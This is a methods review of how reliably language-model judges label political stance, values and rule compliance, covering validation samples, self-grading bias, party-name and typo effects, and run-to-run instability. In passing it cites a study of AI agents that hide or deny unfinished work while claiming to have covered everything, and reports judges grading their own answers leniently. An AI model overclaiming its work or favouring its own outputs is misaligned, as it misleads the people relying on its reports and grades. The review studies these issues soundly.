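Llama 4 Scout matched people slightly more often than the other judges did, yet its flip rate was about two and a half times theirs. A reader could not have predicted this from the human comparison. Estimates of the average effect of wording were much steadier across judges, with single judges differing from the panel by 0.09 points on average. The averages in this study are therefore more trustworthy than the flip rates.

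### Small samples and missing models

In Osman and colleagues' check, 31 of 35 labels for replies were correct (89%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95%), so the judge could be wrong as rarely as once in 20 replies or as often as once in four. For comments, 28 of 35 labels were correct (80%, with an interval of about 64% to 90%). The 35 posts were spread over seven models, or about five each, which is too few to show whether the judge makes more mistakes with some models than with others.

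A sample of 200 still leaves some uncertainty. The 80.5% for ideological mimicry has a confidence interval of about 74% to 85%, and the correlation of 0.63 in the sycophancy study, based on 100 answers, has one of about 0.49 to 0.73. These intervals account only for random sampling error and not for texts that were excluded from sampling.

All 200 answers in the ideological mimicry check came from open-weight models. The study also covers three closed models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and the judges agreed much less often on their answers. Depending on the pair of judges, two judges put an open-weight model's answer on the same side in 70% to 78% of cases, but a closed model's answer in only 40% to 58%. The study reports stance reversals in 9.8% of pairs of written answers from open-weight models and 1.2% of pairs from closed ones. The closed models' rate was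 lower with every judge, so they probably do reverse their stance less often, but the comparison relies on labels that people checked only for the open-weight models.

The human rights study offers weak evidence that human coders have the same trouble with particular models. Its two graduate students gave identical scores to 56% of the answers overall, but to only 2 of the 11 from GPT-4o (18%). Eleven answers are too few to conclude much from, but an evaluator who saw this in a pilot would have good reason to label more GPT-4o answers.

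### Coders who see the judge's label

Osman and colleagues' annotators worked independently of each other, but they could see the judge's label. Deciding whether a label is acceptable is easier than producing one. Suppose a judge labels 100 answers. Sixty are clear, and the judge gets 55 of those right. For the other 40, "for" and "neither" are both defensible. Reviewers who see the judge's labels may well accept all 40, which would give the judge a score of 95%. Coders who work without the labels and split evenly on those 40 would match the judge on about 20, which would give it a score of about 75%.

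The reviewers would also miss a bias if the judge labelled all 40 ambiguous answers "for", because each label would look acceptable on its own. And people who see a suggested label may be more likely to choose it.

The standard for a correct label can also change within a paper. Osman and colleagues later examined 30 posts on which their different ways of questioning a model had given conflicting stances. The annotators found only three labelling errors among the 60 replies and comments, although errors would be more likely in such posts. They also found 22 texts that took a position weakly or with qualifications. The treatment of hedged replies seems to matter more here than outright mistakes, and the figure of 31 out of 35 depends on whether the annotators counted such replies as support.

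Blind coding takes little extra work. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the second expert labelled 100 answers without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. For another step of their own study, which sorted posts into controversial and uncontroversial, Osman and colleagues had two annotators label 200 posts themselves. The resulting kappa of 0.63 is a less impressive kind of figure, but more useful.

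### Choosing a judge on the test sample

Röttger and colleagues tested 104 combinations of model and prompt on 500 answers, chose the best, and reported its score on those same answers. Some of its lead over the others is therefore luck. If all 104 had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the best would score about 80% on 500 answers and nearly 90% on 50.

The real effect in *IssueBench* is probably smaller, perhaps a point or two, because the combinations made many of the same errors and some were truly worse than others. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.73 over its eight prompts and reached 0.76 or 0.77 with four of them, so the choice wasn't due to chance. Still, both 0.77 and 0.88 are more likely to be too high than too low. The usual remedy is to choose the judge on one half of the labelled answers and report its score on the other half.

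Rewriting the codebook after looking at the judge's errors has the same effect. *MA-Bench* includes a partial check for this. The judge's kappa with an expert panel was 0.54 on 190 items and slightly lower, 0.51, on the 137 items that the last revision of the rubric had left unchanged. Few validation reports allow this comparison.

### Authors, colleagues and the public

The two people who reached near-perfect agreement on *IssueBench* had worked on the study together, so a different team might agree less. Crowdworkers answering a yes-or-no question about *Question Time* reached an alpha of only 0.32. Their task was different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the low score is a reason not to assume that strangers will agree as well as co-authors do.

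Sometimes the coders are a poor match for the scale. Fu and colleagues, who work at a university in Taiwan, had members of their laboratory decide which side of the American political spectrum an answer leaned towards. They had hired annotators based in the United States to check the 450 political dilemmas behind their prompts, and American readers were at least as necessary for checking the judge's scores.

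With few coders, the result also depends on who takes part. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, the judge, GPT-4.1, gave the same score as one student for 80% of the answers and as the other for 62%. If the researchers had recruited only one of these students, they would have reported a single figure, and readers would not have seen how much agreement differed between coders.

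Insiders are acceptable coders, and perhaps the best ones, when the codebook defines stance by what is in the text, as *IssueBench*'s does. They can't represent the public when a study draws conclusions about how users will perceive an answer. Robinson and colleagues came closer to representing the public by recruiting more than 1,500 crowdworkers, although all of them lived in the United Kingdom and had some higher education.

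The coders' politics also matter. The accounts of the human checks on sycophancy and ideological mimicry state the coders' connection to the research team but not their political views, so readers can't tell whether the automated judges agree equally well with people on the left and on the right.

### Labels for values

Some evaluations label values instead of stances. A value here is a consideration, such as "transparency" or "personal autonomy", that seems to guide an answer. Values are harder to label because one answer can express several, and there is usually no fixed list to choose from.

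Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 real conversations, using one to four words for each value. This produced 3,307 different values. Six reviewers then examined the output for 80 conversations and found that it matched human judgment in 79 of them (98.8%, with a 95% interval from about 93% to nearly 100%).

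That figure measures the reviewers' approval of the model's output. The reviewers thought of values they would have named, then checked whether the model's list covered them and whether the model had inferred too much or too little. Huang and colleagues say they did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The 80 conversations came from users who had submitted them as feedback, because the study's privacy rules kept people from reading the main sample.

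Blind coding would have been awkward, since one coder might write "clarity" where another writes "transparency", and both are among the five most common labels. But the researchers also sorted the values into 26 categories and five broad groups. Coders could assign those categories without seeing the model's output, which would allow a proper alpha.

The label most like stance, which recorded whether Claude supported, resisted or reframed the user's values, had the lowest approval rate, at 90%. The labelling model often marked Claude as "strongly supportive" when the user had only asked for a persuasive text and Claude had written it. An automated judge of political essays can easily make the same mistake.

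In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. They scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). Claude 4 Opus wrote a new rubric for every request, so a human check of these scores would need to cover the rubrics as well as the labels.

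The agreement figures in Zhang and colleagues' main text are for a different task, in which three AI judges decided whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of the answers, o3 in 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, but judges flagging problems at these rates would agree on 51% to 54% by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more coders, was 0.42.

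One request was for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 model accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to what it left out. Zhang and colleagues say that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, and they sensibly use these to find where the rules need work. Disagreement between judges also makes the results depend heavily on how one combines their verdicts. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models broke the rules in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

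The difference in procedure alone could account for much of the gap between 98.8% and 0.42. The reviewers in *Values in the Wild* approved labels they could see, whereas the three judges each had to reach their own verdict. The two figures therefore don't establish that values are easier to label than compliance.

Studies that name the value in advance and ask for a rating get mixed results. In *ValueFlow* (2026), two annotators independently scored 224 question-answer pairs from 0 to 10, covering 56 values. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.95. The automated judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores and differed from them by 0.79 points on average.

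*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a much weaker match. Its 51 participants rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, and their 3,060 ratings correlated at 0.48 with the judge's. This figure may overstate the agreement, because half of the ratings were for values unrelated to the scenario, which should be fairly easy to tell from the relevant ones. In a separate study in the same paper, weighted kappa was 0.21 between the judge and people and 0.10 among people. The differences between answers may have been too slight to rate reliably, since tailoring an answer to a value raised people's ratings of that value by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale.

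### How many reach the threshold

Few of these studies report alpha, but their figures often put a ceiling on it. For numerical scores, alpha can't be noticeably higher than the correlation, so Fu and colleagues' 0.63 rules out even the 0.667 needed for tentative conclusions. For sides, the limit comes from the number of labels. With three labels, unrelated codings differ at most two-thirds of the time. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' judges and coders chose different sides for 19.5% of the answers, so alpha is at most:

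1 − 0.195 ÷ 0.667 = 0.71

These are the results for the match between judges and people in the twelve studies of stance, values or norms, leaving out *MA-Bench*:

- Six fall below 0.800: the studies of sycophancy, ideological mimicry (for sides), human rights, responses to disagreement, personalised values and single *Question Time* arguments. The best models do pass on the *Question Time* ranking, but only for the clear-cut pairs.
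- *The Culture Within* reports a kappa of 0.80, but from only 20 answers. Its figures for all 105 annotations imply about 0.72.
- Four report too little to tell: *IssueBench*, the politicians' posts benchmark, *Values in the Wild* and *ValueFlow*. If the *IssueBench* judge's accuracy is close to its F1, its alpha would be about 0.72 with all six labels and 0.83 without the distinction of strength.
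- Zhang and colleagues' figures compare judges only with each other, and those fall well short.

In five of the six studies that fall short, the human coders agreed with each other less than with the judge, or only slightly more. This doesn't prove that the judge is as good as a person and the task is just hard. For ideological mimicry, the comparison favours the judge because it sets the panel of judges against the median of three people, which is steadier than any one of them.

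*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* has a better test, which compares an automated judge with two experts. On answers where both experts chose the same one of four outcomes, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Kappa alone would make the judge look interchangeable with a second expert, since it was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. When the researchers reduced the four outcomes to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the match rose to 85.2%, so the judge could usually tell whether a model had backed down but often misclassified how it had responded.

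## Experiments that change the judge, the text or the instructions

A validation sample shows only how often a judge and a person choose the same label. To find out what leads the judge to choose a different one, researchers can run experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They can give the same answers to a second judge, alter a detail of an answer that shouldn't matter, reword the instructions, or run the same judge again. If the labels change about equally in every direction, the effect is noise, but if most of the changes go the same way, it is a directional shift, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

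### Six models and three graders

Anthropic's evaluation of even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The requests are for essays, stories, jokes and other texts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of answers. In November 2025, Anthropic published scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

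Anthropic then had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade a subsample. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of the pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human raters in a similar evaluation had agreed with each other on 85%, and Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

These percentages don't establish whether the models were more consistent than the human raters. The 85% comes from a different evaluation, and neither the post nor its appendix gives a kappa. We can roughly estimate kappa from the published scores, which average 89.5% over the six models. Two graders who randomly called 89.5% of pairs even-handed would agree 81% of the time, so 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57, and 94% to about 0.68. For the human raters, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.70 if half of their pairs were even-handed, but only 0.20 if 89.5% were, so they may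 have been more consistent than the models or much less so.

Anthropic also correlated the scores that different graders gave the models. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With only six models, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.98, so this result is weak evidence that the choice of grader doesn't matter.

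The Claude and GPT-5 graders disagreed most about Llama 4. When Anthropic read the disputed answers, it found two kinds of pairs that GPT-5 sometimes passed and Claude failed. In some, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying that the issue is complex and people disagree. In others, both sides got real help, but one side's answer was clearly better argued. Part of the gap may also exist because Anthropic couldn't match the graders' thresholds exactly, since Claude's score is based on the probability it gives each verdict and GPT-5's on the verdict alone.

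GPT-5's leniency here shifts its judgments in one direction and doesn't affect all models equally. A lenient grader greatly helps a model that often dodges one side's requests but doesn't help one that never does.

*Clash of Languages* found a similar split using a rubric modelled on Anthropic's, and does report kappas. Judges from Cohere, Google and OpenAI each graded the same 2,419 pairs. Kappa was 0.61 between the Cohere and OpenAI judges, 0.28 between the Google and OpenAI judges, and 0.20 between the Cohere and Google judges. Google's judge rated 14.1% of the pairs uneven, and OpenAI's only 2.8%. At those rates, a kappa of 0.28 corresponds to raw agreement of about 88%, which looks nearly as good as Anthropic's 92%.

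Very little of that disagreement is random. Going by the figures, the Google and OpenAI judges differed on roughly 280 pairs, and in 258 of them Google's judge rated the supporters' side as getting more help while OpenAI's rated the treatment as equal. All three judges found the unevenness concentrated on the same topics and in the same direction. The study can therefore identify the topics on which models treat the two sides unevenly, but its estimate of how often they do so varies fivefold depending on the judge.

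The same comparison revealed a more basic error on the rubric's five-point refusal scale, which runs from full compliance to an unhelpful refusal. Scores from the Google and OpenAI judges correlated at 0.73, but Cohere's correlated negatively with both, at −0.35 and −0.49. The Cohere judge had apparently reversed the scale. This mistake would show up in a comparison with almost any other judge, but not in repeat runs of the same one.

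### When a developer's model is the grader

Anthropic's evaluation uses a Claude model to grade Claude, and the grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. The agreement between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 doesn't count against this, because both are Anthropic models and could share this bias. GPT-5 is a better check, although it was also one of the models tested. The Claude grader scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than both Claude models, which is mild evidence against favouritism, but nobody knows what scores an impartial grader would have given.

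*Clash of Languages* measured self-grading directly. Each of its three judges was also one of the models that had written the answers. For each judge, the researchers took the pairs it had written itself and compared its grades with the average of the other two judges' grades on those pairs:

| Judge | Extra pairs of its own that it rated even-handed, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
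| Cohere's Command A | +12.9 | +9.9 to +16.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini | +0.2 | −2.0 to +2.7 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Flash | −0.5 | −1.4 to 0.0 |

The comparison mixes favouritism with general leniency, so it can't by itself show that only the Cohere judge favours itself. Over all the pairs, the OpenAI judge was more than five points more lenient than the average of the other two, but on its own answers it was only 0.2 points more lenient, so it seems to have graded itself rather strictly. Google's result is uninformative because none of the judges found much wrong with Gemini's answers, which left little room for leniency. Cohere's result is the strongest evidence of favouritism, since general leniency could account for at most about six of its 12.9 points.

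Self-grading bias therefore seems to affect only particular judges, so evaluators have to test each one for it or choose a judge from a company with no model in the comparison.

Neither remedy addresses the rubric. Anthropic trains Claude to meet a particular definition of even-handedness and writes the grading instructions to match, so Claude has an advantage over models whose developers had a different ideal. A grader from another company would still apply Anthropic's definition. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

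### Judges that agree about a balanced answer and miss the centre

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a town's dispute over surveillance cameras. Three judges rated every reply from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five that the benchmark treats as left-wing and five as right-wing. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The researchers chose the judges to represent different parts of the political range, with Grok 4.1 furthest right, GPT-4.1 mini furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. The judges agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.84 to 0.91.

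The researchers also gave the judges three control answers whose positions were plain:

| Control answer | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.8 |
| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.6 |

The judges easily told the three answers apart, but they placed the balanced one well to the left of zero. They also agreed more closely on its score than on the score of either other answer. Agreement alone would therefore have suggested that the judges scored the balanced answer most accurately.

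The rubric probably explains much of this. One of its left-wing traits is "nuanced pragmatism", which means weighing competing values instead of holding to absolutes, and one of its right-wing traits is "moral certainty". Suppose a balanced answer gets the midpoint of 10 on the other eight traits, 18 for nuanced pragmatism and 4 for moral certainty. The benchmark subtracts 10 from each rating and multiplies by the trait's weight:

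0.875 × (18 − 10) + (−1.0) × (4 − 10) = 7 + 6 = +13

An answer can thus score +13 for being careful, without favouring any left-wing policy.

This affects the headline result. In one of the paper's two sets of averages, seven of the eight models score from +25 to +39, or from about +9 to +23 when measured from the balanced answer instead of from zero. In the other set, the same seven score from +14 to +28 when measured from zero, which puts one of them slightly to the right of the balanced answer. One balanced control isn't enough to correct the scores properly, but it makes their distance from zero hard to interpret.

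More agreement between judges would not have revealed the problem. Each judge's score has three parts:

score = position of the answer + error all judges share + judge's own error

Comparing two judges' scores for the same answer reveals only the errors they don't share, because the answer's actual position and any shared error affect both scores equally. Agreement statistics therefore measure only the judges' individual errors. Averaging the scores of more judges doesn't reduce the shared error, because every score contains it.

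Judges from different companies may share fewer errors, but they all use the same rubric, so they can still make some of the same ones. To find a shared error, a researcher needs a reference from outside the panel, either control answers or labels from human coders on both political sides. Control answers are easier to get, because anyone can write a few dozen balanced ones and check how the judge rates them.

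### Typing errors that remove the neutral label

Altering the text has an advantage over comparing judges, because it lets a researcher find some errors without knowing the correct label. If a change preserves the text's meaning, the label should stay the same.

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, used 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. Four judges decided whether each answer pointed to the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then put typing errors into about a quarter of the words and had the same judges label the answers again:

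| Judge | "Neither" became a person | A person became "neither" | All labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 4.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 1.7% |

For the first three judges, this is a shift away from the neutral label. GPT-5.4's changes in the two directions are close enough to count as noise. The 3,822 answers come from only 42 basic questions, but a few odd questions don't account for the pattern. Llama's shift appeared in 41 of the 42 when the text had informal spelling and missing punctuation as well as typing errors.

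Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole text to conclude that it supports neither side, but can pick a side from a single intact fragment. That's plausible, though they didn't test it separately. They also assumed that their rules for adding errors preserved the meaning, and didn't have people check the altered texts.

The task concerns social stereotypes, and assistants rarely make typing errors, so the counts don't carry over to political audits of assistants. They are more relevant to judges that label social media posts. More generally, a weak judge's "neither" can be fragile. GPT-4o made the opposite error on indirect tweets, choosing "neither" too often. Evaluators therefore can't assume which way a judge will err and have to test it on texts like the ones in their study.

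### Hiding country names and adding party names

A judge may also react to who is speaking or acting. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poli-Bias*, a study of international conflicts. They gave seven models pairs of invented scenarios that described the same violation of international law with the two countries' roles reversed. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each pair and scored how unequally they treated the countries, from 0 to 15. Every model treated the two countries less equally when they were in real conflict or tension than when they were fictional or uncontested. The difference was 0.50 points for Gemma 4 and as much as 2.11 for one of the Qwen models.

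The judge might have caused that gap by reacting to names such as Russia and Ukraine. To test this, the researchers hid the country names in a subset of the prompts and answers and had the judge score them again. The new scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.97 with the old ones, where 1 means the two sets are identical. Repeating the judgment with the names visible gave 0.99, so hiding them added very little to the ordinary variation between runs.

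Hiding the names still lowered the scores for the real conflicts and tensions by 0.20 points more than it lowered the scores for fictional countries. That difference is a tenth of the largest gap between the two groups but two-fifths of the smallest, so the finding for Gemma is less secure than the one for Qwen.

Changing the judge shifted the scores far more than hiding names did. GLM-4.7, from a Chinese developer, scored the models' answers about real conflicts and tensions 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did. The shift was similar across models, so their ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.93), and 19 of the study's 21 statistical comparisons came out the same way. Abboud and colleagues sensibly base their conclusions on comparisons rather than absolute scores.

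Names matter much more when a judge labels one short text at a time. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* repeated the experiment in which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer attached Austrian party names to statements on immigration, this time with two OpenAI models and two Llama models from 2023 and 2024 as coders. Each model labelled the same 200 statements with no party and with each of four parties:

| Party named in the statement | Change in "positive" labels | Change in "negative" labels |
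|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The centre-right People's Party also made labels more negative, by a smaller amount. These are directional shifts, and they follow each party's reputation. The models reacted to the centrist parties too, which the human coders had not done. (The reanalysis of the human data also shows coders rating statements more negatively when they carried the Freedom Party's name, so the odd result in the original abstract was evidently a slip.)

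Repeating the runs did not reveal this. Each model labelled everything ten times, and alpha between its own runs was mostly above 0.8 and close to 1 for the Llama models. Alpha with the human coders was much lower, averaging 0.43 to 0.56 depending on the model. GPT-4o's alpha with the coders was 0.68 on statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 on the same statements with the Freedom Party's. An evaluator who had validated GPT-4o on centre-left texts would have badly overestimated how well it labelled far-right ones.

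These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive. The contrast with the country names probably also reflects the task. In *Poli-Bias* the judge compares two long answers about the same facts, so it has plenty of information besides the names. A statement such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" leaves the stance unclear, and the party name is the best clue available. Using that clue may be right for a researcher who wants to know what the party meant, but it's wrong for one who wants to know what the text expresses.

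Nationality can have a similar effect. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model, agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to a person from China. This is a shift in agreement, not in stance labels, so it would matter most for a judge that has to rate how convincing or well supported an argument is, as Anthropic's grader does.

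Hiding names can't remove cues that are part of the argument, such as its tone. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares human and model labels for political news articles. On strongly partisan topics, both sets of labels showed the same links between an article's tone towards the topic and its perceived ideology. Where the partisan signal was weak, models without special training overstated the link, and training them on human labels reduced the error. A model without that training would tend to mislabel a balanced article whose tone resembles one side's.

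### The order of the options and the wording of the question

A judge may favour labels in a particular position in the codebook's list. In the data from Ryu and colleagues, before they added any typing errors, another model had labelled about 25% of the answers as pointing to the first person and about 25% as pointing to the second. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 15.1% as pointing to the first person and 29.7% as pointing to the second, while GPT-5.4's shares were almost equal. The researchers didn't swap the two names, so position may not be the whole cause. But a judge that favours one position would produce an apparent political lean if "for" and "against" always appeared in the same order.

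Studies in which a judge picks the better of two answers give mixed evidence on whether the order of the answers affects the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer labelled A on 21 of 29 questions and calls this a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A and the larger GPT-4o every answer B, so the judge may have been favouring its own answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) swapped the order and found the same overall winner, with verdicts about as stable as before. The models being compared differed clearly in quality, however, and order is more likely to matter when the choice is close.

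The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and combine the results, as Abboud and colleagues did. For a stance codebook, this means listing "for" first in half of the runs and "against" first in the other half. This makes a directional shift closer to noise, and it requires no extra runs if the study already plans several.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects verdicts. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning, one asking for "an impartial judge" and the other for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" who works step by step. Two judges compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times under each prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Part of this effect is noise, because the answers in each pair were close in quality and the majority can change by chance when 20 verdicts are almost evenly split. The study doesn't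 show that either wording favours a particular kind of answer.

A change to the question that seems equally small can alter what the judge measures. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025), seven small open models wrote news articles from opposing perspectives and then chose among their own articles without being told each article's perspective. When asked which of two political articles they preferred, all seven chose the Democratic one more often than the Republican, from 52% of the time for Cohere's model to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4. When asked instead which article was the least biased, some models made noticeably different choices.

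The models could often recognise the neutral version of a text, but they often preferred another version. Each economic article in the set had a socialist, a capitalist and a neutral version. Gemma identified the neutral version 85% of the time, and Mistral's model 80%. When asked which version they preferred, Gemma chose the neutral one 40% of the time and Mistral's model 27%, compared with 33% for random choice.

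Each model chose among articles it had written, so it may simply have written better Democratic ones. Either way, "Which answer is better?" is a risky question to ask a judge of political text. A codebook that has the judge identify the text's position and cite evidence from it leaves less room for the judge's own preferences. Kennedy and colleagues found that judgments shifted in one direction between two questions that a careless evaluator might treat as interchangeable.

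### How many runs a stable verdict needs

A judge often gives different labels to the same text across runs, even when its temperature, which controls how random its output is, is set to 0. Many evaluators use this setting and assume that the labels won't change. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, without changing the model version. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely cause is that cloud services process many requests together, which can change how the numbers inside a model round off, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

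Other studies suggest that the task matters as much as the judge. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini label the same 200 answers for stereotypes twice. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent hadn't finished a review, deciding whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed to have covered everything.

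| Study | What the judge decides | Setting | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | Which of two good answers is better | Default temperature, 50 runs | 13.3% and 13.9% of runs differ from the most common verdict |
| Yagubyan | The same | Temperature 0, 10 runs | 2.8% and 7.9% |
| Ayyagari | Which of two answers is better | Temperature 0, 10 runs | 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts flip |
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether an answer contains a stereotype | Temperature 0, 2 runs | 6.0% of labels differ |
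| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | How an agent reported unfinished work | 8 runs | 2.3% of runs differ from the majority |

Labels were much less stable on some items than on others, which the averages don't show. In Yagubyan's study, the flip rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6% on the other 15. The stereotype labels changed mainly in long answers near the cutoff. Most disputes over unfinished work were about whether the agent had hidden the gap or actively denied it, and few were about whether it had been honest. A stance judge will probably be inconsistent in the same way on mildly slanted answers and consistent on one-sided ones.

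Yagubyan also calculated how many runs it takes for the majority verdict to match the majority of all 50. One run did so 86.6% of the time. It took 3 runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%, averaged over all the questions. For the 15 unstable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were too few for 95%. (The abstract gives 15 as the number for unstable questions without making clear that it applies to the lower target.)

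Simple probability explains why the number grows so quickly. Suppose a judge chooses between two labels and each run is independent. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance that the majority is the judge's usual label depends on how often it gives the other one:

| Share of runs with the less common label | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 30% | About 15 |
| 40% | About 65 |
| 45% | About 270 |

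Five or ten runs are enough to show that a judge's verdicts are nearly evenly split. An evaluator can then report the split or send the case to human coders. Running the judge 270 times to find out which verdict is slightly more common makes little sense. Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times and publishing the flip rate with a confidence interval.

Studies that report only averages need fewer runs per answer, because noise in individual verdicts largely cancels out. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 5% of verdicts flipped between runs, but the leading models on each leaderboard were the same in all ten runs. Rankings from the noisier Claude Sonnet judges were less stable, with each judge's top three or top five changing in about half of the comparisons between runs. Much of the remaining uncertainty about neighbouring ranks came from the limited set of prompts,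 so running the judge again wouldn't have reduced it.

Fewer expected results held when the judge changed than when the same judge was rerun. Ayyagari checked 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, based on evidence such as developers' product tiers and public rankings. Twelve of the expected results held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held with every judge that scored them. For a fixed budget, running three judges twice each is therefore likely to reveal more than running one judge six times.

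## One political audit examined topic by topic

Overall agreement figures can hide large differences between topics. In *Clash of Languages*, for instance, disagreements between the Google and OpenAI judges clustered by topic and language. Timoneda's September 2026 audit is worth examining closely because Timoneda published the scoring instructions and broke down the two judges' disagreements by topic.

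### Six systems, two judges

Timoneda tested whether assistants treat users differently depending on their politics. A scripted user chats with an assistant for seven turns and reveals a view on the topic. The user then asks a test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and presses twice for a direct answer. In a comparison condition, the user reveals no view and opens with the test question.

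The topics are abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. For the first three, the user has five versions, ranging from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. The pizza user has three versions and the Nazism user has two, one mildly sympathetic to the Nazis and one neutral. Timoneda ran every version 50 times on each of six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. That made 7,500 conversations with three test answers each. In the abortion conversations, the user then asked about gun control, which hadn't come up before.

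GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the systems under test, also judged 27,828 answers. They labelled each answer "takes a position", "refuses" or "asserts a default", which means it states one side as plain fact. They scored everything except refusals from 0 to 10 on a rubric written for the topic. Timoneda averaged the two judges' scores and left an answer out of the stance results if the judges gave it different labels.

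The rubrics contain some debatable choices. On Catalan independence, an answer that simply defers to the Spanish constitution counts as leaning towards union with Spain and gets a 3 or 4. Claude gave a view on Catalonia in only 22 answers to users who had revealed nothing, and these averaged 4.36, mostly because of this rule. A researcher who considers deference to the constitution neutral would call the same answers balanced. The judges' close agreement on Catalonia doesn't show which reading is right, because both were following the same rule.

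### Agreement by topic

Over all the answers, the judges chose the same label 93.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.885, and their stance scores correlated at 0.923. The separate topics look quite different:

| Topic | Same label | Kappa for labels | Correlation of stance scores | Scores at least 3 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 95.2% | 0.887 | 0.916 | 25 |
| Catalan independence | 93.5% | 0.868 | 0.957 | 44 |
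| Climate change | 88.6% | 0.649 | 0.957 | 25 |
| Nazism | 98.0% | 0.249 | 0.877 | 194 |
| Pineapple on pizza | 93.9% | 0.598 | 0.968 | 11 |
| Gun control | 96.2% | 0.926 | 0.400 | 507 |

The pooled kappa is higher than the kappa for four of the six topics. The average across the six, weighted by the number of answers, is about 0.75. Pooling raises kappa because the assistants often refused to answer on abortion but hardly ever on Nazism. The combined set therefore has a good mix of labels, and the judges get credit for distinguishing answers that could nearly be separated by topic alone.

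Agreement on labels is also a poor guide to agreement on scores. Gun control has the highest kappa and by far the lowest correlation, so the judges agreed on whether an assistant had taken a position but not on where that position lay. On climate change, they often disagreed about whether an assistant that states the scientific consensus is taking a position or asserting a default, but their scores differed by only 0.12 points on average.

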